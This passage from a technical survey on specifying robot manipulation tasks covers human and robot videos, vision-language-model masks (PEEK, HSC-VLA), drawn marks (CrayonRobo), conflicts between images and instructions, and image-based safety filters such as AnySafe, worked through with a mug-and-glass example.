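In real-robot tests after some training on each task, average success was 42%, 42%, 39% and 29% at the four levels, and the quality ratings were 6.3, 6.2, 6.2 and 5.6. Across the individual policies and levels, the ratings track success almost exactly, so these averages do not show whether people gave higher ratings for a faithful manner, apart from whether the robot finished the task.

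None of the main tests in RoboReel, *The Imitator Game*, HOST or CapPro uses two human videos that have the same start and end but differ in how the person does the task. Two videos showing movement past the glass on opposite sides would test whether the robot copies the demonstrated route, as two drawn paths would.

### Which features to copy

Even a robot that understood the video perfectly would not know what the user wanted. Let τ_V be the course of events in the video, and let Φ be the set of features that the robot should preserve, such as the mug's final place, the grasp or the route. The acceptance set is then

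A(V, Φ) = {τ : φ(τ) = φ(τ_V) for every φ in Φ}

The video works like a target position if Φ, the set of features that matter, contains only the mug's final place, and like a trajectory sketch if Φ contains only the path of the hand. With ten features that may or may not matter, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible choices of Φ. The run in the video satisfies all of them, so a viewer cannot tell from it which one the user had in mind.

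A feature of a demonstration may be deliberate, a habit, or a result of having a human hand. The person in a video may hold a mug by its handle because the mug is hot, out of habit, or because their fingers fit through it. A two-fingered gripper might hold the rim more securely. *H2R-Bench* (2026), on turning human videos into robot videos, allows for such differences by not requiring the robot to copy the person's pose or path. But a general rule like this also lets the robot ignore a grasp that the person chose for a reason.

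A robot video avoids some of the differences between a hand and a gripper. In *RoboDemo* (2026), replacing human videos with videos of a robot doing similar runs barely changed the success rate, from 89.5% to 90.0%. A robot video can still contain the operator's habits, and a success rate does not show whether the policy copies them.

The levels in *The Imitator Game* specify how much the robot can still copy in its own scene, but not how much the user wants it to copy. The user may not care about the exact motion even if the table looks the same as in the video, and someone who wanted tea may rather have no drink than matcha. *V-ICAL Bench* (2026), which concerns AI agents rather than robots, counts it as an error when an agent copies a specific action sequence or its timing in a situation that differs materially from the demonstration. Someone still has to decide which differences are material.

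Some features of a demonstration are not visible on video. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the videos for HOST do not show contact forces, so a firm grip and a light one may look the same.

In the mug example, suppose the user films themselves carrying the mug around the glass. Before the robot starts, someone moves the glass onto the route shown in the video. The table compares three ways to interpret the video.

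| Reading | What the robot may do in the new scene |
| --- | --- |
| Put the mug on the tray | Take any route, including one over the glass |
| Follow the path of the hand | Move the mug into the glass |
| Keep clear of the glass | Find a new route around it |

Only the last reading protects the glass, but all three fit the video. The detour is some evidence for the last one. Suppose that half of all users have a rule about the glass and always go round it, while the others go round it 80% of the time out of ordinary caution. After one video with a detour, the probability that the user has such a rule is

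0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

This is barely more than the 50% before the video. If every detour by a cautious user is an independent choice, ten videos with detours would raise the probability to about 90%, but if caution is a fixed habit, more videos of the same person would not help.

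## Letting a vision-language model choose which objects matter

A person watching such a video can often guess which details matter, because they know what mugs and glasses are for. Vision-language models have some of this knowledge, so a designer can have a model choose the relevant objects based on a written instruction. The user then doesn't have to draw anything.

In *PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model takes the instruction and the camera image and outputs two lists of image points. One is a path for the gripper, and the other marks the regions relevant to the task. A program uses these points to edit the camera image, and a separate policy controls the robot from the edited image.

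The program starts with a black picture and uncovers a square around each relevant point. Each square's sides are 8% as long as the image's. The program then draws the path as a line that changes from dark to light red. PEEK's mask removes everything outside the squares from the policy's input, whereas a goal mask leaves the glass out of the goal but not out of the camera image the policy receives.

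The policy uses the same path and mask for 25 to 32 time steps, then the model produces new ones. Each query takes four to six seconds. The policy trains on recordings edited in the same way, so it learns to act with much of the picture black. The method works with any policy that takes images as input.

### Labels based on movement

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters. For this they needed labelled paths and masks for about 148,000 robot recordings from 21 datasets, and a program made them:

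1. It places a grid of points over a frame from the middle of the recording and tracks them through the video.
2. It discards every point that moves less than 5% of the image size. The remaining points lie on the robot or on objects that moved.
3. It blacks out the rest of the image, runs a gripper detector on what is left, and records the gripper's positions as the path.
4. It cuts the recording at moments when many tracked points stop, which usually means that the robot is grasping or releasing something.
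5. For each frame, it labels as relevant the places where the remaining points are now and where they will be at the end of the current piece.

The last step makes the destination visible. A tray doesn't move when the robot puts a mug on it, but the mug's final points lie on the tray, so the squares around them uncover part of it. The tray can stay hidden until the robot has grasped the mug.

The program treats the objects that moved as the relevant ones, which is a form of hindsight labelling. The training data also included about 1.4 million general examples of pointing at things and answering questions about pictures, to preserve the model's broader knowledge.

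### Tests on two robots

Zhang and colleagues tested 3DDA, a policy that uses colour and depth, on a Franka arm. It had learned only from 2,500 simulated runs of stacking coloured cubes. On a WidowX arm, they tested a small policy called ACT and the vision-language-action model π0, both trained on public recordings made with a different table and different objects.

The basic tasks resembled the training data. A second set added clutter, and a third required general knowledge, such as putting a cube "next to the healthy items". Each policy had five trials per task. One comparison method used HAMSTER's paths without a mask. Another, ARRO, finds the gripper and the relevant objects with Grounding DINO and hides the rest.

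The table gives average scores, which include partial credit for reaching or grasping the right object. The averages are recalculated from the individual task scores because some of the published averages don't match those scores.

| Policy | Basic | Clutter | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franka: 3DDA | 50% | 0% | 7% |
| 3DDA with HAMSTER | 79% | 0% | 34% |
| 3DDA with ARRO | 40% | 20% | 25% |
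| 3DDA with PEEK | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| WidowX: ACT | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| ACT with ARRO | 33% | 33% | 8% |
| ACT with PEEK | 65% | 58% | 30% |
| WidowX: π0 | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| π0 with ARRO | 57% | 42% | 8% |
| π0 with PEEK | 77% | 73% | 60% |

PEEK had the highest average in every group. The clearest result is on the Franka arm in clutter, where a path alone did not help and PEEK scored 78%. ARRO's results show that a mask's usefulness depends on which objects are chosen. ARRO's detector often included irrelevant objects on the Franka arm, and it almost always missed the gripper on the WidowX arm.

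Complete successes were less common. In clutter, π0 finished 6 of 15 trials with PEEK and 3 of 15 without. The published success rates for the Franka arm in clutter are a copy of the partial-credit scores. They include 70%, which is impossible in five all-or-nothing trials. Zhang and colleagues report that PEEK made 3DDA 41.4 times as successful, but 3DDA alone completed one trial in 55, and a second success would have roughly halved that ratio.

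They tested the two parts of the method separately in simulated cube stacking. 3DDA succeeded 33.5% of the time on its own, 52.8% with paths, 65.6% with masks and 73.6% with both. The combination was therefore 40.1 percentage points better than the policy alone, 20.8 points better than paths alone and 8.0 points better than masks alone. (The paper's text swaps the last two comparisons and gives the smaller one as 7.9.)

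Zhang and colleagues think masks helped more than paths because the masks hid the third cube, which was not part of the task. The masks may also have conveyed the stacking order. The policy alone often put the wrong cube on top, but a mask that shows only one cube before the grasp indicates which one to pick up.

To measure accuracy, they compared the model's outputs with the program's labels on 1,000 held-out examples. They scored each of the model's masks by dividing the area it shares with the program's mask by the total area the two cover. The average score was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for a model trained to predict only masks. If both masks are the same size, 0.69 means each covers about 82% of the other.

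The predicted paths had an average dynamic time warping distance of 0.12, in units of the image size. They started about 0.04 from the labelled start and ended about 0.14 from the labelled end. If the image covers 60 cm of table, the error at the end is around 8 cm. That can be accurate enough to indicate an object, but not to guide a path that has to clear a glass by a few centimetres.

These figures measure agreement with the rule that relevant things move. They don't show whether a person would have marked the same regions.

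### The case for delegation

A user of PEEK only has to write a sentence. The vision-language model marks the relevant regions again every few seconds, whereas a person marking them by hand would have to redo the work whenever the scene changed. A policy that no longer sees the distractors can't reach for one by mistake.

Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *HSC-VLA*, describe a two-armed robot that handles goods on supermarket shelves. A vision-language model breaks the instruction into steps and, for each step, draws boxes around irrelevant items, which a program then blacks out. In dense clutter, the robot succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the best policy that received the full image.

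The system's planner and its separate policies for different skills may also account for part of the gap. But the choice of mask matters. In one multi-step task, success was 10% with a fixed mask and 72% when the model could update it. The model can also uncover regions that turn out to be important after a failure.

Liu and colleagues state their aim as a condition on the policy π. For any two images I_a and I_b that differ only in irrelevant details,

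π(Ψ(I_a), s, g) = π(Ψ(I_b), s, g)

where Ψ is the masking step, s is the state of the robot's joints and g is the current step of the task. If the two images differ only in the packaging of a nearby product, the robot should indeed act in the same way. If they differ in where a glass of water stands, it may need to act differently.

### Task relevance and user relevance

An object is task-relevant if the robot needs information about it to follow the instruction. It is user-relevant if what happens to it, or how the robot moves around it, can affect whether the user accepts the run.

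| Object | Task-relevant? | User-relevant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mug | yes | yes |
| Tray | yes | yes |
| Glass of water | only if it blocks the robot | yes |
| Sheet of paper | no | no |

A mask based on task relevance treats the glass like the paper. Suppose the glass is equally likely to stand in any of four lanes between the mug and the tray. A policy that sees the glass can choose a free lane. If the mask hides the glass and nothing else reveals its position, the policy's choice of lane can't depend on where the glass is, so the mug hits the glass in a quarter of runs. More training would not help, because the glass's position is missing from the input.

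PEEK's labels make this problem likely because they depend on whether an object moved. If the people who recorded the data always steered around a glass, the program labelled it irrelevant, but it would have labelled the glass relevant if they had knocked it over. The more carefully people avoid an object, the less the labels train the model to show it to the policy.

The glass may still be partly visible if it stands close to the mug or the tray, because the uncovered squares include some of their surroundings. The vision-language model might also draw a path around the glass, since it receives the whole image and learns from recorded paths, some of which presumably go around obstacles. But a policy that drifts from the path can't detect that it is getting closer to a masked glass. Zhang and colleagues masked 3DDA's point cloud as well as its image, so depth wouldn't reveal the glass either.

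None of the tests included an object that the robot had to avoid, so it is unclear how often the model would draw a detour around one. A user could add "without touching the glass" to the instruction, but this might not be enough, because the model never learned from its labels to uncover an object so that the robot could avoid it.

PEEK hides everything that the model doesn't mark as relevant. The system of Liu and colleagues has a safer default because it hides only what the model marks as irrelevant, so the glass stays visible to the policy if the model overlooks it. However, the model is supposed to mark irrelevant objects that may interfere with the current step, and that could include a glass between the mug and the tray.

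### Systems that keep obstacles in view

Some later systems represent obstacles explicitly. In *ObstaDiff* (2026), a detector divides the view from a camera on the robot's hand into target, obstacles and background. The policy uses a mask for each, together with a depth image, to approach the target.

In *MOSAIC*, Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier systems of this kind for considering only the target and, at most, its destination, while ignoring what is around them. They train a vision-language-action model to predict separate masks for the target, the destination and the obstacles, while leaving the rest of the image visible. During training, a program also measures how close each object comes to any part of the arm shortly before and after the current moment, and the model learns to attend to the places where contact is most likely.

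The robot did not reliably avoid obstacles even when they were kept in view. In cluttered simulated scenes, the full system succeeded in 55.4% of runs, but about 29% of those successes involved a collision, so only 39.2% of runs were both successful and collision-free. Without the obstacle mask, success fell to 52.7% and collision-free success to 38.7%. The mask seems to have slightly increased overall success, with almost no effect on collision-free success.

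The obstacle category also doesn't distinguish the glass from the paper. The program weights objects by how close they are to the robot, not by how much the user would mind a collision.

### Asking a language model about preferences

An earlier method, from *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), could include an object to avoid if the instruction mentioned it. The method gave GPT-4 the instruction and a list of the object types and colours that could occur in a simulator, and GPT-4 answered whether each one mattered for the task. A program turned the answers into a mask, and the policy learned from a few dozen demonstrations with only the mask as input.

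For "sweep the block without touching the pan", the relevant objects included both the block and the pan. Policies trained on these masks did about as well as policies trained on masks from hand-picked features, and the method took users much less time. In a variant, the user could check GPT-4's list and add or remove items. In the mug example, a user who saw "mug, tray" could add the glass if they noticed it was missing.

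Peng and colleagues also tried giving the policy the original image along with the mask. In tests with new colours or an added distractor, the policy was more robust with the mask, whether or not it also received the original image, than one that learned directly from the image and instruction. Including the original image would be a simple safeguard against a mask that hides too much, although it could distract the policy again in heavier clutter.

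The method still depended on what the user wrote. A follow-up paper, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a user who wants the robot to avoid electronics but only says "throw away the can". The mask then leaves out a drill or a laptop on the floor. To find such unstated preferences, the follow-up method looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the robot moves differently although the masks are the same. For example, the user steers the robot around a drill in one demonstration and straight across a shirt in another.

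GPT-4 then proposes preferences that could explain the difference and assigns each a probability p_i. The method measures how uncertain GPT-4 is by the entropy

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

If the entropy H is below 1, the method adopts the most likely preference; otherwise it asks the user. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.64, so the method would adopt the first preference. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09, so it would ask. Once the preference is settled, GPT-4 chooses the relevant objects again, taking it into account.

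In simulation, policies trained this way tended to do better than those based on the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four of nine tasks. In a user study, 12 participants found that describing a preference took less effort than editing a list of relevant features. On a real four-legged Spot robot, the resulting policy avoided a laptop after training with a drill.

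For the mug task, a user could provide one demonstration in which the mug detours around the glass and another in which it passes straight over the paper. GPT-4 might infer that the user wants to protect things that can spill. The new mask would show the glass, but not whether the robot may pass above it or how much distance to keep, so the policy would have to learn this from the demonstrations. Peng, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their preference query uses only the starting scenes, not how the movements differ, and suggest adding avoidance distance.

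### Finding the chosen object in the image

Once a model has decided that the glass matters, it still has to find the glass in the image. *Point-It-Out* (2025) describes a three-stage benchmark for this skill. In the first stage, the model marks an object or part that the question describes, such as "the non-empty mug". In the second, it works out what to mark from a task, such as where to push to close a drawer. In the third, it produces a gripper path.

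The first two stages contain 501 questions about images of homes, kitchens, robots and road traffic, with regions marked by people. For a model that outputs a box, the score is

s = overlap(predicted box, marked region) / overlap(tightest box, marked region)

where overlap is the same ratio of areas that Zhang and colleagues used for their masks. Dividing by the score of the tightest possible box avoids penalising models because a rectangle can't match an irregular shape.

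Adding a colour, position or other constraint to the description caused most models little difficulty. Object parts were harder, and even strong models scored below 0.5. On questions about where to act on an object, the best model scored below 0.4. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The constraints in these questions identify an object, as "the glass on the left" does, and don't restrict what a robot may do, so "keep away from the glass" would not fit the benchmark. The published examples of safety questions are all about driving. For the third stage, an AI judge rates paths by their direction, the points they reach and whether they could complete the task, but has no separate criterion for avoiding obstacles.

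The results suggest that a model asked to find the glass would have a good chance of finding it. But the benchmark always specifies what to look for or what task to consider, so it doesn't test whether a model asked to move the mug would take the glass into account.

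## Combining words, images and drawn marks

A user who thinks of the glass can name it in a sentence, circle it in a picture, and add a photograph of the mug on the tray. Taken literally, an outcome satisfies this combined prompt only if it satisfies every part. Adding parts can therefore tighten a prompt that is too loose, such as a sentence that allows any spot on the tray, but it can't loosen one that is too strict. If the photograph shows the sheet of paper in one place, adding a sentence about the glass doesn't allow the paper to be anywhere else. The user would have to write something like "ignore the paper", and the robot would have to interpret this as referring to the photograph.

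### Earlier ways of mixing words and pictures

*VIMA* (2022) defines a prompt as a sequence in which each element is either text or an image. An instruction to put one object into another can use a picture of each object in place of its name. The user can also define a made-up word such as "dax" with a picture and then use the word in the instruction.

*Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests whether policies use both the words and the pictures in a prompt. When the researchers replaced the words with nonsense, every policy still did better than chance. Hiding the words reduced success more than hiding the pictures did, but this may be partly because all the instructions began with words, so a prompt without them had an unfamiliar start.

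*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, a policy that accepts either a sentence or a goal image. One network turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a pair of images showing the start and the goal. Training makes the two lists similar when they describe the same task and dissimilar otherwise. At first, the networks mostly learned to match sentences and images from the same scene, whatever the task. He and Myers then chose up to half of the mismatched examples from the same scene, so the networks had to distinguish the tasks.

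He and Myers trained GRIF on 7,000 recordings with instructions and 47,000 without. In a real-robot test with 15 tasks, GRIF generalised best, while a policy trained only on the recordings with instructions completed none. But GRIF's encoding describes the change from start to goal, and He and Myers note that it is poorly suited to instructions such as "pour the water slowly". "Carry the mug round the glass" would probably get much the same encoding as "put the mug on the tray".

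*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes a policy that takes both a demonstration and a sentence as input. In one test, the demonstration identified only the object and the sentence identified only the container. Although the inputs were complementary, the policy did only about 3 percentage points better than one that received the demonstration alone.

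### CrayonRobo's coloured marks

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CrayonRobo*, describe a system in which the user draws on a picture of the current scene to show how the gripper should make contact with an object:

- A blue dot marks the contact point.
- A red line shows the direction of the gripper's z-axis, along which it approaches the object.
- A green line shows the direction of its y-axis, which is at right angles to the z-axis and determines how the gripper is turned around it.
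- A yellow line shows which way the gripper should move after contact.

A program finds the marks by their colours and writes their coordinates and directions into a text prompt. Li and colleagues include these numbers because drawn lines can overlap. The model uses the picture and the text to predict the contact point and the directions in 3D. For a longer task, the user marks one picture per step.

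An orientation in space needs three numbers, and each drawn line supplies only one, its angle in the picture. Even with both the red and green lines, the model must infer the third from the object's appearance.

Li and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 successful contacts in a simulator, using prompts that ranged from the dot alone to all four marks. Part of the training loss penalises departures from the drawn lines:

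L_P = Σ_i (1 − cos θ_i)

Here θ_i is the angle between drawn line i and the predicted direction projected back into the picture. The robot is thus explicitly trained to follow the marks, but nothing enforces this when it runs.

The table gives success rates in simulation. The robot had to move a part such as a door or a lid by a minimum distance. The "seen" objects had new shapes but belonged to categories from the training data, while the "unseen" ones belonged to new categories.

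| Prompt | Seen | Unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue dot | 42% | 37% |
| Blue dot and red line | 55% | 50% |
| Blue dot, red and green lines | 70% | 68% |
| All four marks | 74% | 72% |
| All four as text only, nothing drawn | 69% | 68% |

The two orientation lines together add 28 points for seen objects and 31 for unseen ones. The yellow line adds only 4, but without it a hand-written rule already made a reasonable guess at the movement. Li and colleagues always added the marks in the same order, so the figures don't show how much the green line would add without the red one.

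For the last row, Li and colleagues trained the model on unmarked pictures, with the numbers in the text. They conclude from the lower scores that the two kinds of prompt work together. But the text repeats what the marks show, so this is evidence for giving the same information twice, not for combining different information. The text contains no goal or reason, only a request for a contact point and orientation "for manipulating the object".

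The orientation lines specify gripper rotation, which a trajectory sketch omits. Li and colleagues reimplemented RT-Trajectory because its code was not available, and their version succeeded 57% of the time on seen objects and 52% on unseen ones. They attribute much of the difference between this version and their own method to imprecise gripper rotation.

Software can also choose the marks. A detector puts the dot at the centre of the object, and GPT-4 picks the lines from 32 candidate directions. With these automatic marks, success fell to 64% and 62%. In 40 trials over five tasks, a real arm succeeded 32 times with hand-drawn marks and 29 times with automatic ones.

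For the mug, the user could put the dot on the handle, draw the gripper's orientation and mark an upward movement, then mark the tray in a second picture. These marks show how to hold the mug in more detail than the earlier formats. But no colour marks an area to avoid, and the route between the two pictures is unspecified. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't directly avoid obstacles, and suggest adding a separate motion planner.

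### Commands from whole tasks to image positions

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, express everything as text, including positions in the image. Their policies accept six kinds of command:

| Kind | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Task | Put the carrot in the pot |
| Subtask | Reach for the carrot |
| Motion | Move left |
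| Gripper path | Move from one image position to another |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given image position |
| Combination | Move left from one position to the carrot at another |

The training commands came from existing robot recordings with about 38,000 task labels. Pretrained models found and tracked the objects and the gripper. Google's Gemini model then divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and rewrote each one in the different styles, producing nearly 2 million commands. In training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual task label.

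To find out which kind works best, Chen and colleagues had a person watch the robot and issue commands, with at least two seconds between changes. When the person could use any kind, the robot completed nearly all the tasks. With only one kind allowed, the best choice depended on the problem:

- Points and gripper paths worked best when the policy didn't recognise an object's name.
- Motions worked best for tasks that involved spatial relations, and were the most effective single kind overall.
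- Tasks and subtasks were never the best kind, but were reliable for familiar steps such as reaching for a known object.

So no single level of command was best. The best command depended on the policy's weaknesses as much as on the user's wishes. A person who wants the carrot in the pot doesn't care about its pixel coordinates, but may have to supply them if the policy can't interpret the word "carrot". The test also measured what an attentive person can achieve by correcting the robot repeatedly, which is easier than writing one complete prompt in advance.

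A vision-language model can choose the kind of command for the user. In multi-step tasks, Gemini 3.0 did better with every kind of command available than with subtasks alone. In one run, a pointing command sent the gripper to the wrong banana, so the model switched to motion commands.

Even a simple motion command can be ambiguous. Given the command "move left", the policy tends to move left towards an object rather than just left. This helps when the user wants the robot to pick something up, but it could be harmful when the user wants to steer a mug into empty space, away from a glass.

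### When a picture contradicts the words

If two parts of a prompt contradict each other, the robot cannot satisfy both. It could stop and ask, or follow a fixed order of priority. Most learned policies do neither, so the outcome depends on their training.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small vision-language-action model trained on short movements in a stated direction, such as lowering an object. They kept the instruction and the joint readings fixed and changed only the camera image. The table shows how often the predicted movement went in the instructed direction (guessing would give 50%) and its similarity to the demonstrated movement (1 means exactly the same direction).

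| Camera image | Instructed direction | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The one recorded with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| Hidden | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another image of the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

When the image conflicted with the instruction, the policy followed the instruction less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The image therefore pulled the policy away from the instruction rather than only adding noise. The test covers one model, with 100 cases per condition, and the conflicting image was the camera's view of the scene rather than a drawing or a goal image from the user.

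Lin and colleagues blame an imbalance in the training data, where a recording contains hundreds of images but usually only one instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) offers a similar explanation, based on Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) P(l | a, o)

Here a is the action, o the camera image and l the instruction. Suppose that in a familiar scene, 99% of the recorded runs go to the bowl on the left. If an instruction fits the bowl on the right 20 times as well, the probability of going right is still only

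(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%

To fix this, Lin and colleagues first trained the policy on instructions and movements without images. With the image hidden, the policy then moved in the instructed direction 99% of the time, and 95% of the time when the joint readings came from an opposite movement. They didn't repeat the test with a conflicting image, so it is unclear how well this policy would follow the instruction in that case.

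Whether a policy follows its instruction or the task suggested by the scene can depend on its training. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 by replacing a scene's usual instruction with one for another task that was possible there. When training had included ten tasks in the same scene, both policies carried out the new instruction in 97% of runs. When the arrangement of objects had always identified the task in training, OpenVLA-OFT almost never followed the new instruction and carried out the scene's usual task instead. In those scenes, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of runs, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%.

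The policies seem to learn to use words only where the training scenes alone don't determine the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) supports this explanation. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from a policy's internal activity with over 99% accuracy, even when the prompt hardly changed what the robot did.

A policy can also respond to the right word and still act in the wrong place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that π0.5 and related policies respond to the object named in the instruction, but tend to go to where that object stood in training. If the user names a glass that someone has moved, such a policy might go to the glass's position in training.

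### Drawn marks against words

Another experiment by Xie and Alanwar comes closest to testing a mark against words. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of ten tasks, so that either the square or the instruction was enough to identify the task. When the two conflicted after training, the policy carried out the instruction in 92% of runs, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, the policy completed the square's task only 7 to 8% of the time. It had apparently never learned to use the square, because the instruction already identified the task.

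The result may not apply to sketches, because a square in the corner is an arbitrary code, while a line or a circle marks a place. In MolmoAct's test with drawn corrections, the instruction fitted both bowls and didn't contradict the line. In CrayonRobo, the numbers in the text come from the marks, so the two normally agree. Editing the numbers so that the text specifies the mug's rim while the dot marks its handle would test which one the model follows.

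Even a mark that agrees with the words may have little effect. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes a method that highlights the user's object in the image. An existing policy didn't reliably use the highlight when the instruction still used a phrase like "my cup". The policy did well only when a program also rewrote the instruction to match the highlighted object. Rewriting the instruction without the highlight helped little.

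Training with marks can help, but the benefit depends on the type of mark and how it is supplied. *Point What You Mean* (2025) trains the policy on instructions together with a first camera image on which a box marks the target. *VP-VLA* (2026) reports lower success when a single point replaced the crosshair, or when the marks were drawn directly on the main camera image instead of being supplied separately.

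### Whether anything tells the user

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight vision-language-action models with 1,413 faulty instructions. Some contradicted themselves, and others named a missing object, assumed a false spatial relation or asked for something physically impossible. Each run was compared with a run of the same model with a valid instruction in the same starting scene.

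The models usually kept going when given a faulty instruction, and they completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of these runs, depending on the model. When the instruction contradicted itself, π0.5 completed the original task 93.8% of the time, compared with 95.0% for valid instructions.

When a model failed at a task it had completed with a valid instruction, the gripper still covered on average 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the target, so failure didn't mean that the model had detected the problem. To a user, such a run would look like a clumsy attempt rather than a refusal.

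Hou and colleagues also added a request to the prompt for the model to check the instruction and hold back if it was faulty. No model improved on all four measures of behaviour. With this request, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 points less often under faulty instructions, but its success with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. These models output only movements, so they cannot directly ask a question. Hou and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model to detect false assumptions and reply with a correction before acting. Such training seems more promising than relying on a request in the prompt.

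### A combined prompt for the mug

For the mug task, a combined prompt could have three parts:

| Part | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sentence "Put the mug on the tray, and keep it away from the glass, which is full and could spill" | The task, the object to protect and the reason | How far away to stay, and whether passing above is allowed |
| A circle around the glass | Which glass the user means and where it is now | What the circle means, and whether it should move with the glass |
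| A photograph of the finished table | The mug's exact place on the tray | Whether the positions of the paper and the glass matter |

Words and drawn marks help explain each other. Suppose a user circles a glass in an image and writes, "Keep away from this glass, because it is full and could spill." The circle alone could mean "pick this up", but the sentence rules that out. If there are two glasses on the table, the circle shows which one is full. The reason could also help with cases the user didn't mention, because a robot that understood it would avoid bumping the table as well.

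But the prompt doesn't specify which part has priority. Suppose that the user asks for at least 10 cm between the mug and the glass, while the photograph shows them 6 cm apart. No final scene satisfies both. Most people would probably give up the exact place on the tray, since the reason for the distance is to prevent a spill. A planner could do the same by discarding every course of events that breaks the distance rule, then choosing the one that ends closest to the photograph:

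τ* = argmin_{τ ∈ A(F)} ‖cam(s_T) − I‖

Here F contains the states in which the mug is less than 10 cm from the glass, and I is the photograph. The robot must then obey the rule and treat the photograph only as a hint. If the photograph took priority instead, the robot would put the mug 6 cm from the glass. The same three-part prompt is compatible with either priority.

The conflict can also arise after the user has finished specifying the goal. If someone moves the glass, the word "glass" still refers to it, but the circle now surrounds an empty patch of table and the photograph shows the glass in its old place. A robot that prioritizes the photograph might pick up the full glass to put it back.

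The user could add "if you can't do both, keep clear of the glass", but a policy trained only on prompts whose parts agree has no training examples in which that sentence changes the right action.

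## Telling a robot what to avoid

A rule such as "keep clear of the glass" can take priority over the rest of a prompt if a separate program, such as a safety filter, enforces it. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. The policy can still treat its goal picture, drawn path or instruction as a hint, while the filter makes the rule binding.

### Why a goal picture cannot mean "never"

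A goal picture describes only the end of a run, whereas a prohibition applies to every moment. Let ℓ(s) be the distance in state s between the mug and the forbidden space, with negative values for a mug inside that space. The robot obeys the prohibition if

min_t ℓ(s_t) > 0

Suppose the distances at five moments are 20, 9, −2, 8 and 20 cm. Checking the minimum, −2 cm, would detect the violation, but checking only the final distance, 20 cm, or the average, 11 cm, would miss it.

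A picture also can't express negation. A photograph of a spill looks the same whether the user wants a spill or forbids one, so the system needs a separate input for outcomes to avoid.

### AnySafe

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for which the user supplies a photograph of an unwanted outcome, such as chocolates lying in a part of the table that should stay clear. The user can replace the photograph without retraining the filter.

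The filter relies on a world model, which encodes each camera image as a list of numbers z. Comparing these encodings directly works poorly, because they don't reflect what a user would count as a similar failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network, the projector, to turn z into a second encoding z̃. They calculate how similar two training images should be from the positions of the objects in them, and train the projector until the cosine similarity of the two encodings matches. (Cosine similarity runs from −1 for lists that point in opposite directions to 1 for lists that point the same way.) If z_c is the encoding of the user's photograph, the margin is

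ℓ(z; z_c) = −sim(z̃, z̃_c)

It falls as the scene comes to resemble the photograph.

The scene counts as a failure when its margin is at or below a threshold δ. The researchers set δ by conformal calibration. They take N pairs of images that should count as the same failure, calculate the margin for each pair, and sort the results. If α is the share of failures they are willing to miss, δ is the ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉-th smallest margin. With 99 pairs and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. If that margin is −0.7, every scene with a similarity of at least 0.7 counts as a failure. As long as new pairs resemble the calibration pairs, a new matching pair is guaranteed to have a margin of δ or lower with a probability of at least 1 − α.

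A scene can look safe when it is already too late to prevent a failure. The filter therefore learns a value function, which in its basic form is

V(z; z_c) = max_π min_t ℓ(z_t; z_c)

This is the margin at the worst moment still to come, if the robot does its best from now on to avoid the failure. Training uses a version with a discount factor γ just below 1:

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min{ ℓ(z_t), max_a V(z_{t+1}) }

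With the minimum, a bad moment counts against every earlier state from which the robot can't avoid it. Later progress can't make up for a small shove to the glass, as it can in Ebert and colleagues' planner, which sums costs.

Reinforcement learning trains the filter on the world model's predictions, and each practice run uses a random image from the training data as the outcome to avoid. Any recorded image can therefore serve as a prohibition, much as hindsight labelling can turn any recorded image into a goal.

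When the robot runs, the world model predicts the state z′ that would follow the proposed action. If V(z′; z_c) is above δ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action it predicts to be safest. Suppose δ is −0.7 and the current similarity is only 0.5. If the similarity would reach 0.75 after the proposed action however well the robot then reacted, V(z′; z_c) is −0.75 and the filter replaces the action.

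### A simulated car and a real arm

The simulation involved a car that always drives at 1 m/s and can turn by at most 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m. The photograph shows the car somewhere in the arena, and the forbidden zone is a circle with a radius of 0.5 m around that place. A car heading straight for the centre has to start turning about 52 cm before the edge:

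√((0.8 + 0.5)² − 0.8²) − 0.5 ≈ 0.52

A filter that reacted only at the edge would be too late.

Agrawal and colleagues let each filter's own safety policy drive from 250 starting states in which it was still possible to avoid the zone.

| Filter | Runs that stayed out of the zone |
| --- | --- |
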